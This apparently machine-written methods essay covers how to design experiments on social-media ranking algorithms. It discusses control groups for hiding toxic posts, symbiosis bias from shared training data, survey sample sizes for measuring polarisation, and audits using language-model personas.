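In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an extension hid toxic posts and comments for 60% of participants, hid nothing for 20%, and hid posts and comments at random for the remaining 20%, at about the same rate as in the groups with toxic content hidden. Among the 664 people in the main analysis, hiding toxic content worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations after six weeks, relative to both control groups combined.

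The random-hiding group helps rule out the shorter feed and the act of hiding as explanations for the harm from hiding toxic content. Random hiding had no detectable effect on symptoms, and the harm was 0.20 standard deviations when measured against that group alone.

Matching the overall rate of hiding may not be enough. If toxic posts are more often political than other posts, hiding them removes more political posts than random hiding does. A stricter control would hide as many political posts and as many non-political posts as the treatment does, choosing at random within each kind.

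In an experiment with four custom feeds, the shared clicks-only feed is the active control, as long as it comes from the same server and has the same length and delay as the others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* equalised delays by having its server return every list after half a second, including lists it had not changed. Researchers could add a group that keeps its ordinary feed, to compare the new feeds with what people use now. But this group cannot replace the clicks-only feed, because it differs from the other conditions in too many ways.

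### Keeping the feedback loops apart

Randomly assigning individuals to conditions does not keep the conditions separate if their ranking algorithms all learn from the same clicks and likes. The reward might lead people in one condition to click more extreme posts, and those clicks would then move the posts up in every other condition. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias and argues that an experiment should let each algorithm learn only from the people who see its recommendations.

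A simplified example shows how much the error can matter. Suppose that, without a reward, the percentage of clicks that go to extreme posts is 15 plus half of what it was in the earlier clicks the ranking learned from. With a reward, it is 20 plus half that earlier percentage.

| Invented data | No reward | Reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition learns from its own users | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
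| Two equal conditions share their data | 32.5% | 37.5% | 5 points |

With shared data, both rankings learn from the same average of 35%, so the experiment measures only the immediate effect of the reward and not the half that builds up through the loop.

Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Separate data.** The researchers randomise individuals, but each ranking learns only from users in its own condition. Each ranking then has less data, which may harm one more than another, especially if the conditions differ in size.
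- **Whole communities.** The researchers group users who influence one another's recommendations and assign each group to one condition. This preserves more of the data but works only if little influence crosses between groups.
- **Separate users and posts.** Each condition has its own users and its own random share of the posts. This breaks more of the links, but leaves each ranking with fewer posts to choose from.

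Even when a change is limited to certain countries, it can affect users in others. Brennan and colleagues analysed a test on a large recommendation system that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the untreated countries, engagement with the promoted items was higher where users had previously consumed more of the same content as users in the treated countries. Data from the treated countries had apparently affected recommendations in the untreated ones.

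Separate data suits custom feeds best, because the researchers keep the counts themselves and all conditions can still use the same posts. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, uses this approach on a Bluesky news feed run by the company Graze. The plan permanently assigns each user to one of nine parallel worlds of about 1,000 users, with three worlds for each of three ranking rules. Each world has its own counts of interactions and views. Posts drop out after 48 hours, so new posts keep restarting the competition for attention.

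The three rules differ in how they adjust for the number of people who have already seen a post, not in λ or η. A four-condition experiment could still use the same structure, with several worlds per condition, because a world is equivalent to a run.

Some influence would still cross between worlds. The baseline rule in the Graze trial also counts interactions from the rest of Bluesky, which a four-condition study should leave out. Posts show the same like counts in every world, so a user in a condition without a reward may click a post because it has thousands of likes, even though likes don't affect the ranking there.

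### How many people the surveys need

Measuring affective polarisation takes far more people than measuring clicks. The effect of 0.03 standard deviations in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is a reasonable benchmark. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the same project, gives three reasons why a platform-wide change might do more: the extension did not reach phones, people who are less polarised share posts that are less polarising, and writers would adapt to the new ranking. But the effect here could also be smaller, because most of the project's alternative rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, whereas λ and η affect it only indirectly.

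The index may also make the effect look smaller than it was. The gap in warmth fell by 0.042 standard deviations (1.48 ÷ 35.07), and the gap in how comfortable people felt having friends from each party fell by 0.034. An index combining the two, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, should have moved by at least their average, 0.038. The published 0.027 suggests that the team averaged the standardised answers without rescaling the result. Detecting an effect of 0.042 would require about half the sample needed to detect one of 0.03.

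With the earlier formula for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, detecting a main effect of 0.03 requires 7.85 ÷ 0.03², or about 8,700 people per condition (about 35,000 in all). Detecting an interaction of the same size requires four times as many people, about 140,000 in all.

Surveying people before the experiment reduces these numbers because much of the variation in the final answers was already there at the start. If r is the correlation between any two of a person's answers and m is the number of surveys after the feed changes, then adjusting for one baseline survey gives:

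> proportion of the original sample still needed = (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m − r²

The Challenge's results suggest that r is about 0.7 for the gap in warmth. Some 5,000 participants answered at least one later survey. Comparing their answers once, without a baseline, would have given a standard error of about 1.1 degrees. The actual standard error was 0.79, which corresponds to about half the variance. With r = 0.7, a four-condition experiment would need these totals:

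| Surveys per person | Main effect of 0.03 | One feature's effect of 0.03 with the other on | Interaction of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 35,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Baseline and one later | 18,000 | 36,000 | 71,000 |
| Baseline and two later | 13,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Baseline and four later | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

The savings shrink with each additional survey. Even with an unlimited number of later surveys, the experiment would still need about 7,300 people for the main effect, because repeating the questions cannot remove stable differences between people that a single baseline fails to capture. The savings also depend on the effect being equally large at every survey.

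Short surveys inside the feed make it easy to repeat a question. Piccardi and colleagues collected a median of about ten answers per person on feelings towards the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* had a low response to its weekly questions and found no significant effects with them. Answers given while reading may also reflect a passing reaction, so they should not replace a later survey.

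The totals are correct only if participants' answers are independent, but everyone in a world is exposed to the same ranking history. If worlds of 1,000 people in the same condition differed in average polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations, the total of 35,000 would nearly double. Smaller worlds would reduce this increase but give each ranking less data.

They also include only people who complete the surveys. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,701 who kept the extension for a week, and only 53% of its participants answered a later survey. Recruitment cost over $400,000. At the same rates, recruiting enough people for 13,000 to complete the surveys would cost about $1 million. Even with that budget, it might not be possible to find enough people, since the team reports that it had essentially saturated the American consumer-research industry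 for a few weeks.

An experiment on attitudes therefore probably needs a platform's cooperation, especially if it tests the interaction. Independent researchers with a custom feed should make audience polarisation their primary outcome and treat surveys as secondary. If all 9,000 users expected in the Graze trial answered a baseline and two later surveys, the trial could detect a main effect of about 0.035, before allowing for differences between worlds.

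### Testing exposure with artificial users

Testing what a feed shows is cheaper because it needs no human participants. For *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election, each controlled by a language model playing a persona. They built the personas from census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political types. Several accounts shared each persona and its instructions but differed in one attribute visible to X (age, gender or location).

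The accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures to content. The "For You" feed showed them more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological "Following" feed, and the size of the difference varied with the persona's ideology. Changing one personal detail also affected what an account saw, but the same change could have opposite effects for different personas.

This design separates the effect of who users are from the effect of what they do. Both are inputs to personalisation, so the design does not separate personalisation from an engagement reward. Researchers could add pairs of accounts that open the same posts, with only one account in each pair also liking them. Any difference between the two feeds beyond chance would show how a person's own likes change their feed on X. It would not measure the engagement reward, which depends on everyone's likes, and a thousand accounts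 are too few to change what is popular on X.

Personas are more useful on a custom feed, where the researchers control both settings. Before inviting people, a team could use them to check that left-leaning and right-leaning users get identical lists at λ = 0, that η changes the order, and that every list follows the template. The team could also see whether the four feeds differ enough in exposure to justify an expensive survey. These differences would be only as realistic as the personas' clicks and likes, so the personas should click and like at rates measured in people. The team should then reset all the counts so that the language models' activity does not affect what the first human users see.

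Language-model personas cannot replace the survey. If a model playing a Democrat gives colder answers about Republicans after a week on a feed, that is not evidence that a person's feelings would change.
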